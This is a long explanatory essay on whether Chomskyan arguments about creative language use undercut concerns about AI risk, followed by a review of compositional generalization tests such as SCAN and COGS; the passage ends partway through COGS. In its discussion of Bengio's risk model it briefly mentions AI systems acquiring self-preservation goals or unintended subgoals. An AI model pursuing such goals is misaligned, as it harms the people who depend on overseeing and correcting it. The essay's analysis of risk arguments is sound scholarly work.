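# Does evidence on how language models generalize undercut linguistic arguments against AI risk?

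## The argument from language and its premises

Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether these programs use language the way people do. Some commentators argue that powerful or dangerous AI is far off or impossible because language models lack the creativity of human speech, which they consider a mark of real thought. Part of this argument can be tested, because researchers can measure how language models generalize, meaning whether they behave correctly in cases that differ from those in their training.

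A government that accepts the argument from language has little reason to regulate AI against catastrophe, and a company has little reason to pay for prevention. If the argument is faulty, both are relying on a fact about language that may have no bearing on what AI systems can do. The dispute continues, and the neurolinguist Grodzinsky (2026) wrote *How Deeply Human Is Language?* partly for linguists who fear that their discipline may soon disappear.

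In numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human language use shows a creative capacity: people produce and understand new sentences without limit, and what they say fits the situation although nothing in the situation dictates it.
2. Real thought requires this capacity, or the capacity is the mark of real thought.
3. Language models lack the capacity.
4. A system without real thought cannot have the abilities that would make AI dangerous, or will not have them soon.

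Conclusion: serious risk from AI is remote.

The two wordings of premise 2 differ in strength. If thought requires the capacity, a system without it does not think. If the capacity is only a sign of thought, its absence proves much less, because a system could think without showing that sign. Premise 3 also concerns only language models, while the conclusion concerns AI in general. The computer scientist Newport points out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the systems that win games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with language models. The argument must therefore also assume either that dangerous AI would have to come by way of language models or that the other kinds of AI lack the capacity too.

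### Language models, grammar and risk

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network receives the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

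Most commercial models go through further training, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) mentions this stage but still maintains that "their sole function is to predict the next word". That describes the form of the output, which is produced token by token, but is less accurate about the content, because after such training the probabilities reflect both what people tend to write and which answers scored well. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so that it takes many actions towards a goal.

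The linguistic side of the dispute starts from generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky made central to linguistics from the 1950s onwards. A generative grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and what structure each has. A toy grammar with ten names, five verbs and the single pattern name, verb, name, as in "Ann admires Bob", yields 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences. Suppose a second rule makes a name followed by "thinks that" and any sentence a sentence too. The grammar then also yields 5,000 sentences that use this rule once and 50,000 that use it twice. There is no longest sentence, because the rule can always be applied again. Linguists call the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of new expressions from finite parts *productivity*.

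Chomsky separates knowledge of such a system (competence) from its use (performance). A speaker who loses track of a sentence after six nested uses of "thinks that" still knows the rule but has reached the limit of their memory. *Universal grammar* is Chomsky's term for the theory of the inborn faculty that, on this view, lets children acquire a grammar from little evidence.

Premise 1 describes more than productivity. A program that applied the toy rules at random would be productive, but nobody would call its output conversation. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a paper on creativity in AI, reserves the word "creativity" for using a productive capacity in ways that don't depend in a fixed way on identifiable stimuli but are still appropriate to the situation. Chomsky calls this the creative aspect of language use. For example, one visitor looking at a painting may remark on the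 frame, and another on a dead uncle. The painting determines neither remark, yet both make sense to a companion. The distinction affects premise 3 because showing that a network combines words by rule is evidence about its productivity, but does not settle whether its speech is free from stimulus control and appropriate to the situation.

"AI risk" here means harm from capable systems that pursue ends nobody intended, or that people misuse. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks the case for catastrophe into four statements and combines their probabilities as P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of two routes to disaster opens up. In one of these routes, an AI acquires a wrong goal of self-preservation or subgoals of its own. P_D is the chance that existing defences suffice. Because the factors are multiplied, the total is close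 to zero if any one of them is. The argument from language would bring a factor close to zero by showing that sufficiently capable systems will not arrive.

A machine that escapes control is only part of the concern. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent systems would confer and the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies. He adds that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. Premise 4 must therefore also rule out abilities that would be dangerous under human control.

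### The 2023 essay

The best-known statement of the linguistic case is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in the *New York Times* on March 8, 2023. It contrasts the human mind with a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was then a director of AI at a technology company. In a later interview, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023), Chomsky credited Watumull as the actual author and described himself and Roberts as consultants who agreed with the text.

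One sentence of the essay contains premise 1 and much of premise 2. It says that language lets the mind make "infinite use of finite means", a phrase from Wilhelm von Humboldt, and so create ideas and theories with universal reach. For premise 3, the essay contrasts the child, who builds a grammar quickly from very little data, with programs that consume hundreds of terabytes. It adds that the programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, predict without explaining, and may well misread a sentence such as "John is too stubborn to talk to".

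The essay records only one example of model behaviour at length, a conversation about ethics. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people, and the program listed considerations on both sides. When pressed for its own view, it replied that it had none. Watumull then asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, and it answered that responsibility lay with the people who design and use it. The essay describes this as "something like the banality of evil".

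The exchange is weak evidence about what a language model can produce, because the authors themselves report that programmers had restricted ChatGPT on controversial subjects. They answer that the restriction was necessary because the system could not reason from moral principles, and they cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which flooded the internet with racist and misogynistic messages in 2016. They may be right about the chatbots of the time, but they are still using one conversation with one restricted product to support the general claim that such programs either overgenerate, endorsing truths and falsehoods alike, or undergenerate, committing to nothing. This claim is closely linked to premise 1, because ordinary speech is both free and fitting, and the authors complain that the machines cannot produce speech that is both.

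Chomsky and colleagues infer from these differences that there are "significant limitations on what these programs can do" and that the programs have "ineradicable defects". They allow that the programs may be useful in narrow domains, such as helping with programming or suggesting rhymes for light verse. They write that the day when mechanical minds surpass human ones may come, "but its dawn is not yet breaking".

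All of this is about machine intelligence. The essay makes no claim about takeover or extinction, and it does not present the machines' limits as a reason for calm. It warns that machine learning may degrade science and debase ethics by building a mistaken idea of language and knowledge into technology. Others drew the conclusion about risk, but the essay supports the first three premises and partly supports the fourth, since it argues from a lack of human-like thought to a lack of ability.

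### Who draws the conclusion about risk

Within days or weeks, a Futurism news article extended the essay's argument to AI risk, calling the idea that the systems will take over the world "impossible" because they lack human-like understanding. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Noam Chomsky* (2023) preserves the article's headline, "AI Isn't Coming For Us All, You Idiots". Bove (2023) was more cautious in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, writing in *Fortune* that AI equal to human intelligence was still far away and that the technology might remain "a toy and occasional tool".

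Critics on the left, where Chomsky has many admirers, anticipated this reading. ZNetwork's *Artificial Intelligence* compares the essay's reasoning to that of a scientist who declines to look at a reported perpetual motion machine because he knows that no such thing can exist. The scientist may be right about perpetual motion even as the machine, whatever it is, gains users and does damage. The ZNetwork piece faults the essay's logic for assuming that only human methods can reach human-level results, and warns that in practice readers will conclude that nothing important is happening.

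Chomsky does not hold premise 4. When asked about regulation in April 2023, in *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), he said that "the threats are real enough" and doubted that there was any practical way to contain them. Nine days later, he told Polychroniou that chatbots cannot in principle match human linguistic competence, but that it was quite possible that future engineering projects would surpass human performance. The dangers he named in that interview were practical: errors in automated patient care, and missile defence without human judgment, which "would be the end of human civilization". According to The News International's *US philosopher remarks AI may possibly move on independently*, he called the claim that AI could learn to kill people within two years "mostly science fiction", but granted that AI might at some point "move on independently".

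The Wolfram Institute's undated essay *Human Language and Machine Language* argues explicitly from language to safety. It claims that the fear of AI deciding to kill everyone rests on a misunderstanding of language. On this account, human language is an animal's language that grew out of needs and social bonds, serving humans much as grooming serves chimpanzees. Its animal element supplies motivation. Language models, the essay argues, draw statistical inferences from the surface of text and want nothing, so no level of intelligence would give them an instinct for predation.

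Unlike the version in the numbered argument, this version of premise 4 holds that the machines are harmless because they lack motives, and it makes no claim about their abilities. The essay also allows large exceptions: someone might invent an algorithm for artificial motivation, people might use AI to kill, and AI might kill by mistake while a person is trying to do something else. The last exception is close to what safety researchers mean by a system that pursues an unintended end.

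Other writers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. In a November 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, Benjamin Riley argues that better models of language will not produce intelligence that matches ours, because human thinking is "largely independent of human language". Chomsky also doubts language models, but he regards language and thought as closely intertwined. If Riley is right that thinking is largely independent of language, premise 2 is doubtful.

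*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum post that follows the physicist David Deutsch, bases its argument on the creation of new explanations instead of language. It rejects the usual case for AI risk because, it argues, models only remix their training data. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, agrees about the remixing and would be surprised if a model trained on a single language invented a new one by 2050. But Heninger calls it "pretty wrong" to conclude that nobody needs to worry, since a system that recombined the skills of capable and terrible people from the past could be dangerous enough.

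### Three strengths of the claim

Premises 3 and 4 have different versions, which different evidence can support or refute, and writers often switch between them. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* usefully separates the claims that machine superintelligence is impossible, that existing methods will peak, and that superintelligence is very far away.

One version of the argument holds that no machine could ever reproduce some element of human thinking, such as creativity. Failures by today's models cannot establish this, because future designs remain untested, and a single success by any machine would refute it. The view has had support among AI researchers. In a 2022 poll of 97 of them, cited in the taxonomy, 22% expected that AI with general human-level ability would never happen. Chomsky and colleagues do not go so far, since they grant that such AI may one day exist.

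The essay's main claim is that no system like ChatGPT can achieve understanding, which "cannot" occur if such programs continue to dominate the field. Chomsky told Polychroniou that the defect is in the basic design, so more data and another trillion parameters would only improve the simulation. Newport defended a related position on engineering grounds in September 2026: scaling language models will not be nearly enough for superintelligence, though pursuing it can cause serious harm through hacking. The essay's claim is strong enough that one trained network doing what the design supposedly forbids would refute it. Repeated failures that persisted as models grew would support it.

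The claim depends heavily on what counts as the same kind of system. If a model with reward training and tools is a new kind, the model's successes don't refute the claim. But the claim then offers little reassurance, because developers are free to build the new kind.

One version of the argument is only about present systems. Tests can check it directly, but their results go out of date. An error ChatGPT made in March 2023 is evidence about a program that later models have long since surpassed. This version is also the least reassuring, since it could be true even if AI becomes dangerous next year.

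The kinds of evidence line up with the premises roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Premise | What it can help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of ordinary human speech | 1 | Whether speech is unbounded, free of fixed triggers and still appropriate |
| Reasoning in people who have lost language | 2 | Whether thought requires language |
| Tests of composition, grammar and new sentences in neural networks | 3 | Whether models are productive, and how much data they need |
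| Records of what AI systems achieve and what damage they do | 4 | Whether dangerous abilities depend on human-like thought |

Defenders of premise 3 may answer that good output never shows thought. TechTalks argues that inferring cognition from good output affirms the consequent. If a robot had shot Lincoln, Lincoln would be dead, but his death does not show that a robot shot him. The logic is sound, but behaviour can still make one explanation more probable than another, which is how people ordinarily judge that others think. And if real thought is an inner process that no performance could reveal, a system might lack it and still carry out a long and harmful project, so premise 4 loses its support. Premise 4 is more plausible if real thought does show in performance, but premise 3 then has to be defended against the experimental evidence.

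## Creative language use from Descartes to language models

Premise 1 depends on the creative aspect of language use, which has three parts. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, takes these parts from Chomsky's writings and argues that language models do not have all three together.

Human speech is *unbounded*, because speakers can produce indefinitely many new sentences, even though much everyday talk consists of stock phrases. It is *stimulus-free*, because the surroundings may elicit a remark without causing it. An observer could not determine what a person will say from any list of situations or bodily states. Speech is also *appropriate*, because other people recognize a remark as fitting, might have said something similar themselves, and have thoughts on hearing it that correspond to the speaker's.

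Creative language use requires all three properties at once. A smoke alarm responds appropriately, but it has only one message, and smoke triggers it. The toy grammar, when run at random, is unbounded and independent of stimuli, but its output fits the situation only by chance. Someone who could form any English sentence, but spoke only when a particular cue forced a particular sentence, would be productive without being creative.

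### Descartes' language test

René Descartes raised the issue in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637. He held that nature works like a machine, through parts that push on one another. He asked how anyone could tell a machine built to look like a person from a real person, and one of his two tests was language. In the passage that Carchidi quotes, Descartes grants that a machine might utter words, even particular words when something acts on its body. He denies that it could arrange words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever people say in front of it, which even the least intelligent people can do. Descartes wrote little else about language, as Chomsky (2011) acknowledges in *Creative aspect of language use*, but the observation mattered a good deal to Descartes's general position.

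Descartes's follower Géraud de Cordemoy set a more demanding test in 1668. He would accept that another body had a mind if its signs had no fixed connection with its own state but agreed with the signs he had made to express his thoughts. The signs should also give him new ideas related to what he already had in mind.

Current chatbots reply in varied ways, and mostly to the point, to almost anything a person types. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could do this. In a note, Carchidi cites a 2022 suggestion by another scholar, Rees, that the early models GPT-3 and LaMDA might have crossed Descartes' threshold. Carchidi's case therefore rests on another element he finds in Descartes' passage, that the speaker declares a thought of its own volition.

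### From stimulus control to mystery

The issue returned in the 1950s in a dispute about behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as responses to observable stimuli. B. F. Skinner applied this approach to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). Chomsky's 1959 review objected that Skinner had made the word "stimulus" meaningless. Someone looking at a red chair may say "red" or "chair". Skinner could attribute the first answer to the chair's colour and the second to its being a chair, but only after hearing the answer, so his explanation could not predict what the person would say. According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), this review began the revival of rationalism that Chomsky continued in his 1966 book *Cartesian Linguistics*.

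Another objection to behaviourism came from productivity, the ability to produce and understand new sentences. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that learned associations between stimuli and responses cannot account for this ability, so Chomsky and others proposed internal mechanisms that combine parts into wholes. A grammar explains how people can handle new sentences, but not why a speaker picks one available sentence over another.

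Chomsky therefore divided Descartes' problem in two. One part was how a finite device can generate an infinite set of expressions, which linguists could study because Alan Turing and other mathematicians had shown in the 1930s how this is possible. The other was how people use the device creatively. In *The Galilean Challenge*, Chomsky writes that linguists have learned much about the internal system, "but its free creative use remains a mystery". He quotes two neuroscientists who said that, even for an act as simple as raising an arm, science has some idea of the puppet and its strings but no insight into the mind of the puppeteer. Chomsky considers creative language use a likely candidate for a problem that human minds are not equipped to solve, just as rats are not equipped for some human problems, but he does not say that the mystery is certain to last.

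The philosopher James McGilvray explains this pessimism in his introduction to the third edition of *Cartesian Linguistics*. He writes that scientific tools work well with things that are determined or random. In his view, the free use of language is not determined, because it is uncaused, and not random, because it is typically appropriate. He concludes that nobody should try to build a science of how people use language, although there can be a science of the mental machinery that makes it possible.

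The argument leaves out processes that combine chance with structure. Suppose that four remarks about a painting would all be fitting, and that some process in a visitor's head picks one of them, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The painting doesn't determine which remark the visitor makes, but the remark always fits. Language models choose their words in roughly this way. This doesn't prove that people do, but it shows that speech can be neither fixed nor arbitrary and still come from a process that science can describe. The hard part is explaining how a speaker narrows an unlimited set of sentences to the few that fit.

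### Turing's test

In 1950, Turing proposed the "imitation game" as a test of machine intelligence. A judge converses in writing with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge takes it for the person. Turing meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Unlike Turing's test, Descartes' test treats speech as evidence that the speaker really has a certain property. Chomsky has compared it to a litmus test for acidity. A machine could therefore pass Turing's test without changing Carchidi's view. In 2024 Carchidi already thought it a real possibility that GPT-4 could pass, and the psychologist Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writes of a "post-Turing test era". Carchidi argues that Turing's test consists largely of questions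 and answers, that passing it settles no scientific fact about minds, and that the machine has no choice but to take part.

His last point is about how the test is arranged, which a transcript would not show. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a similar objection to Turing, wanting self-directed expression from a machine before he would credit it with experience. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this demand leads to solipsism, because the only way to be sure that a machine thinks would be to be the machine. The Cartesian test has the same difficulty, since Descartes and Cordemoy could only infer other people's free will from their speech.

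### Carchidi's case against language models

Carchidi argues that language models are stimulus-controlled because a model given an input will produce a likely continuation of it. The model will not stay silent, change how it generates text or open a conversation unless it is instructed to. In his view, choosing randomly among likely tokens doesn't change this, since the model is still bound to its input and its programming.

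He grants that models are unbounded in a weak sense, because they can recombine words without limit and some of the results are new. He is interested in a stronger sense, in which language is an instrument for thought and self-expression, and he doubts that models have such an instrument. He bases this doubt partly on experiments on grammar, which is a separate matter from whether language is used freely.

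On appropriateness, Carchidi points to the training in which people score a model's answers. This training gives the model the goal of meeting users' and developers' expectations, so its answers are appropriate in the way a tool is suitable for a job. In his view, the need for this training shows that the underlying model cannot use language appropriately by itself.

Carchidi disputes claims in linguistics, such as the claim that language models are theories of human language. He does not argue that AI is weak or safe. He leaves open the possibility of a creative machine, but expects that it would need a radically different architecture with purpose-built modules, and he is unsure whether computation alone could be enough.

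*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, an anonymous manuscript from 2026, follows Carchidi's reasoning closely and extends it to newer systems. The title draws on a contrast that Chomsky attributes to Descartes between machines, which may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined, and people, who are often inclined but not impelled. Someone inclined to make a remark could still withhold it, which someone impelled to make it could not.

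The anonymous author calls a model's relation to its surroundings *functional appropriateness*. People decide by their own purposes whether a model functions or malfunctions. OpenAI described its 2019 model GPT-2 as far from usable. By 2023, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. In the author's view, developers had shaped the later models more closely to human needs without making them any freer. The same goes for a model that disproves a mathematical conjecture. Even if the model in some sense understood that the disproof was correct, the author writes, its output would still be a function of its input.

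If, as the author concedes, a system could make and understand a mathematical discovery without being creative in this sense, then a lack of such creativity does not limit what the system can achieve. The author agrees, sees no barrier to widespread social and economic effects, and adds that a productive capacity can be useful precisely because it behaves mechanically. The most developed defence of premise 3 therefore does not support premise 4.

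The manuscript argues that agents make no difference either. It reviews a published catalogue of eighteen design patterns for agents, including agents that criticize their own plans and groups of agents that vote. In every pattern, the agent serves a goal that a person has supplied. Tools and repeated steps extend what the model can produce, but each action still traces back to an input, even if it comes later.

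The manuscript's most colourful example is Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had published more than 120,000 posts, discussing unionization and a religion called "Crustafarianism". The author is unimpressed because people register the agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a "heartbeat" function periodically prompts them to take part. This is a good reason not to treat Moltbook as evidence of spontaneous machine conversation, since an agent's interest in a subject shows little about the agent when a person chose the subject.

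### A mechanistic reply

The strongest reply is *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect of language use* (Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis, 2026), part of an exchange about *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). Futrell and Mahowald, both language scientists, argue that language models can inform linguistics without replacing it. Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis want to go further. They call language models the first viable scientific models of creative language use and reject Chomsky's view that it is a mystery. They suggest that four mechanisms are likely to be central to explaining it.

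One is the size of a model's *feature space*. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a property of the text, such as its topic or a sarcastic tone. Networks can store more features than they have artificial neurons because the patterns can overlap. Sripada and colleagues cite research that found millions of features in a model, enough to register very fine differences between contexts.

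*Attention* is the operation that picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text. At each position, the network gives the available tokens weights that add up to one, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. A word from several pages back can therefore influence the next word more than the sentence just before it does. According to the commentary, attention makes a model sensitive to the course of a conversation.

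Generating text step by step accounts for the novelty. A model assigns a whole text the probability

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

so it never needs to have stored the text as a unit. If there were ten reasonable choices at each of twenty positions, the model could produce 10²⁰ different passages of twenty tokens.

The fourth mechanism is *reinforcement learning*, the further training on scored answers. Sripada and colleagues credit it with fitting language to goals and situations. Carchidi cites the same kind of training as proof that a model's appropriateness is merely functional. They agree on what the training does but disagree about whether a capacity that came from outside correction can be genuine. The origin of a capacity seems a poor test of whether it is genuine, since children also learn from other people's reactions which remarks are out of place.

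According to the commentary, creative language use emerges only at large scale, which would explain why earlier dialogue programs never came close to it. Those programs also differed from language models in design and in how they learned, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale. Citing tests from 2023, the commentary acknowledges that models often have trouble with irony, indirect requests and conversational implication. It also acknowledges that the most impressive models learn from far more text than any person encounters.

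A more serious gap is that none of the four mechanisms concerns freedom from stimuli. Features, attention and reinforcement learning help to explain why a reply is fitting, and step-by-step generation explains why it can be new. Sripada and colleagues describe the human capacity as going beyond associations between stimulus and response, but they don't separately argue that models are free of their inputs in Carchidi's sense. A language model does go beyond such associations, since the same last sentence can lead to very different replies depending on the text before it. Carchidi would accept this and say that the whole preceding text is the stimulus.

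The linguist Resnik (2026) raises another objection. He accepts language models as tools but denies that they are models of human cognition. He imagines two aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and argues that we would have no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. This weakens the claim that language models explain how people speak creatively. It does not affect the more modest claim that a describable mechanism can produce new and fitting speech, and McGilvray's argument gave reason to doubt even that.

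### Hard cases for being stimulus-free

Suppose that a colleague asks when the meeting starts and Maria answers "at four". The question triggered her answer, and the calendar determined its content. The answer still has to count as creative language use, because Descartes' test consists of replying to what people say. Carchidi's distinction between eliciting and causing is meant for such cases. On this view, the question elicited Maria's answer but did not cause it, because she was free to ignore the question, make a joke or ask why it mattered. Observers cannot see from a single reply that she could have responded differently, but they can see that people respond to similar questions in different ways.

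Language models also respond to the same question in different ways, and they sometimes refuse or ask a question back. Carchidi allows for refusals by saying that a model will not decline to answer "absent internal or external instructions to the contrary". The anonymous manuscript makes a similar exception, "unless programmed otherwise", and adds that such programming merely reinforces the point. With these exceptions, no refusal can count against the claim, because a defender can always attribute it to training.

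A language model can keep writing without a new prompt. Once it has written 10,000 tokens from a 20-token prompt, the prompt makes up about 0.2% of the text. Developers can even start a model with only a marker that a text is beginning, so that the surroundings supply no subject. On the anonymous author's view, such a model would still need external stimulation to set it in motion. That stimulation explains why the model produces a text, but not why the text is about whaling rather than taxes.

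People start conversations unprompted, and a language model on its own does not. But a developer can close this gap with a timer that runs the model every hour, and it would be odd if a timer made the difference between lacking a mind and having one. The manuscript avoids this result by counting the timer as another stimulus. By that standard, an alarm clock that wakes a person would also count as a stimulus for what the person says afterward.

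An agent that sets its own subgoals is harder to describe as merely following its input. If asked to repair a program, it may find that a component is missing, search for a replacement and rewrite another part of the program to fit. The user may not have known about the component. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* discusses a related type, the "proactive goal creator", which gathers data from its surroundings to anticipate what a user wants. It maintains that the actions of such agents remain predictably linked to inputs. In the repair example, those inputs would have to include the original request, every file the agent opened and every result it received. Someone who had only the request could not predict the steps. An agent can therefore be "tethered to its input" and still do things that nobody asked for or foresaw.

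The last case is random input, where a random number, rather than any feature of the surroundings, picks the subject. The anonymous author reasonably replies that randomness alone proves nothing, since the behaviour must also be intentional and appropriate. But a language model can write something sensible about a randomly chosen subject. The author also requires that people judge the behaviour appropriate without regarding the machine as an extension of themselves, which is a condition on the judges' attitude. Judges who mistake a machine for a person would seem to meet this condition, yet the author dismisses that situation as the suspension of disbelief on which Turing's game depends.

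### Whether behaviour could settle the question

The answer differs between the cases because "stimulus-free" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, speech is stimulus-free if many different utterances u are possible given s, everything an observer could record about the speaker's surroundings. P(u | s) is then spread over a wide range. This property is observable, and people clearly have it, as Chomsky's objection to Skinner established. Language models also have it when the program samples from their probabilities, since a single prompt can produce many different answers.

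In the strong sense, speech is stimulus-free only if nothing determines it, not even the speaker's internal state. A language model's output fails this test because it is a function u = f(s, θ, r) of the input s, the parameters θ and the random numbers r used in sampling. Anyone who has all three and repeats the computation exactly will get the same text. Nobody can do this for a person, perhaps because no such function determines human speech or because nobody can record the state of a brain in enough detail.

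The anonymous author finds the second explanation unproven, because someone who says that human speech has causes too complicated to trace, like the motion of leaves in the wind, is assuming what needs to be shown. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the opposite view. The failure to find the causes of a remark is weak evidence that it has none, particularly when those causes would be inside the brain. Descartes, in a passage on the will that Chomsky quotes, wrote only that "we do not feel we are determined by any external force". People can have that feeling and still be determined by something they do not feel.

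The manuscript also holds models and people to different standards. Its author says that Skinner's problem does not arise for language models, because an observer can identify the controlling stimulus, the prompt, in advance. But Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was that stimuli do not allow anyone to predict what a speaker will say. An observer can predict from the prompt alone that a model will answer, but would have to run the model to learn what it will say.

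The behaviour of computer programs has already counted against one version of the claim. The linguist Mark Baker argued in 2007 that people judge whether a remark is appropriate by its meaning, and that this takes a kind of reasoning to the best explanation that seems beyond computation. He thought it made sense, then, that no program had reproduced creative language use. Programs now give appropriate replies on almost any subject, so his argument has lost most of its force, at least for appropriateness as listeners judge it. Carchidi keeps the conclusion by distinguishing functional appropriateness from the human kind, but the distinction depends on the speaker's freedom, and listeners cannot tell the two kinds apart.

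Carchidi acknowledges that setting up a test for a machine, or directing it to produce the outputs under examination, makes the search for creativity "nearly self-defeating". But people in psychology experiments also follow instructions and answer prompts, and nobody concludes that they have stopped being free. Carchidi says he would be impressed by a machine that, once built, acts on its own without prompts, programmed instructions or repeated patching to keep its output sensible.

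Such a comparison could at least measure the modest sense of the term. Researchers could let agents run for weeks with no assigned topics, record every input they received, and do the same for human volunteers. Other people would then try to predict each speaker's next remark from the record, and judges who did not know whether a person or an agent had made the actual remark would rate how appropriate it was. If the volunteers were much harder to predict than the agents but spoke just as appropriately, Carchidi would have evidence of a difference in kind, or at least in degree. If the two groups scored alike, only a thesis about free will would remain of his claim, and no experiment on language models could confirm or refute it.

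## Compositional generalization in small networks

Experiments can test productivity, though they may never settle whether speech is free of causes. A researcher can teach a neural network some words and ways to combine them, hold back certain combinations, and see whether the network handles those correctly. Success on this test is called *compositional generalization*. It bears on premise 3 because a system limited to familiar combinations would lack even the mechanical part of linguistic creativity.

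### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn framed this debate in 1988, when neural networks were becoming a serious rival to symbolic programs as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property *systematicity* and held that thought has it too, so that anyone who can think the first thought can also think the second.

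Their next premise is that symbol systems explain systematicity. Suppose the mind stores a thought as a structure such as loves(John, Mary), which it builds from separate symbols by a rule that works for any pair of names. The same symbols and rule are then enough to produce loves(Mary, John).

They argued that neural networks offer no such guarantee, since a network could respond correctly to one sentence and not to the other. An engineer might build a network that contains symbols and applies rules to them. But that network would merely implement a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, and the symbols would still explain its behavior.

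Whether a network merely implements symbols may matter to a psychologist, but it does not affect what the network can do. A pocket calculator merely implements arithmetic, and it still adds correctly. So only the claim that networks fail to be systematic supports the argument from language, and experiments can test that claim.

The cleanest experiments use small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter controls all of their training data. A commercial language model has processed so much text that nobody can be sure a given combination is new to it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem "combination leakage" in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

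### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of compositional generalization. The network receives a command in simplified English and has to produce the matching sequence of actions, drawn from a set of six. The grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words.

One of them is "jump around left after jump twice". "Twice" repeats an action, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Around left" means turning left and then acting, four times, so "jump around left" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. "After" means that the second half of the command is carried out first. The correct answer therefore has ten actions and starts with JUMP JUMP. A learner could work this out after seeing "jump" only on its own and the other words in commands about walking and running.

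Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They divided the commands into training and test sets in different ways.

| Split | Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | All 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | The 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
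| Held-out "turn left" | "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Held-out "jump" | "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On random splits, the networks reached about 93% accuracy when training covered only 4% of the commands, so they did more than memorize. But most of this generalization consisted of joining familiar pieces. Even when training covered 2% of the commands, every piece that "and" or "after" joined in a test command had also occurred in training, about eight times on average.

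"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because LTURN is part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left", so it appeared in sequences during training. JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". The researchers also measured the similarity between the networks' internal representations of commands, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

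Adding combinations with "jump" to the training data gradually raised accuracy on the remaining combinations, to 38.3% with eight examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times would have needed none of these examples. Even the successful networks made strange errors. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

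The networks did poorly on longer sequences partly because they stopped too early. When the researchers forced the best network to continue to the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The "jump" test may not have been fair. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they and their colleague Loula avoided this problem by testing new arrangements of words that the network had already seen in combination, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

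### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers very little of English. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had networks translate a wider range of English sentences into logical formulas that represent who did what to whom. The training set of about 24,000 examples had systematic gaps. For instance, it contained "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence with a hedgehog as the object, and the test included "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test had 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

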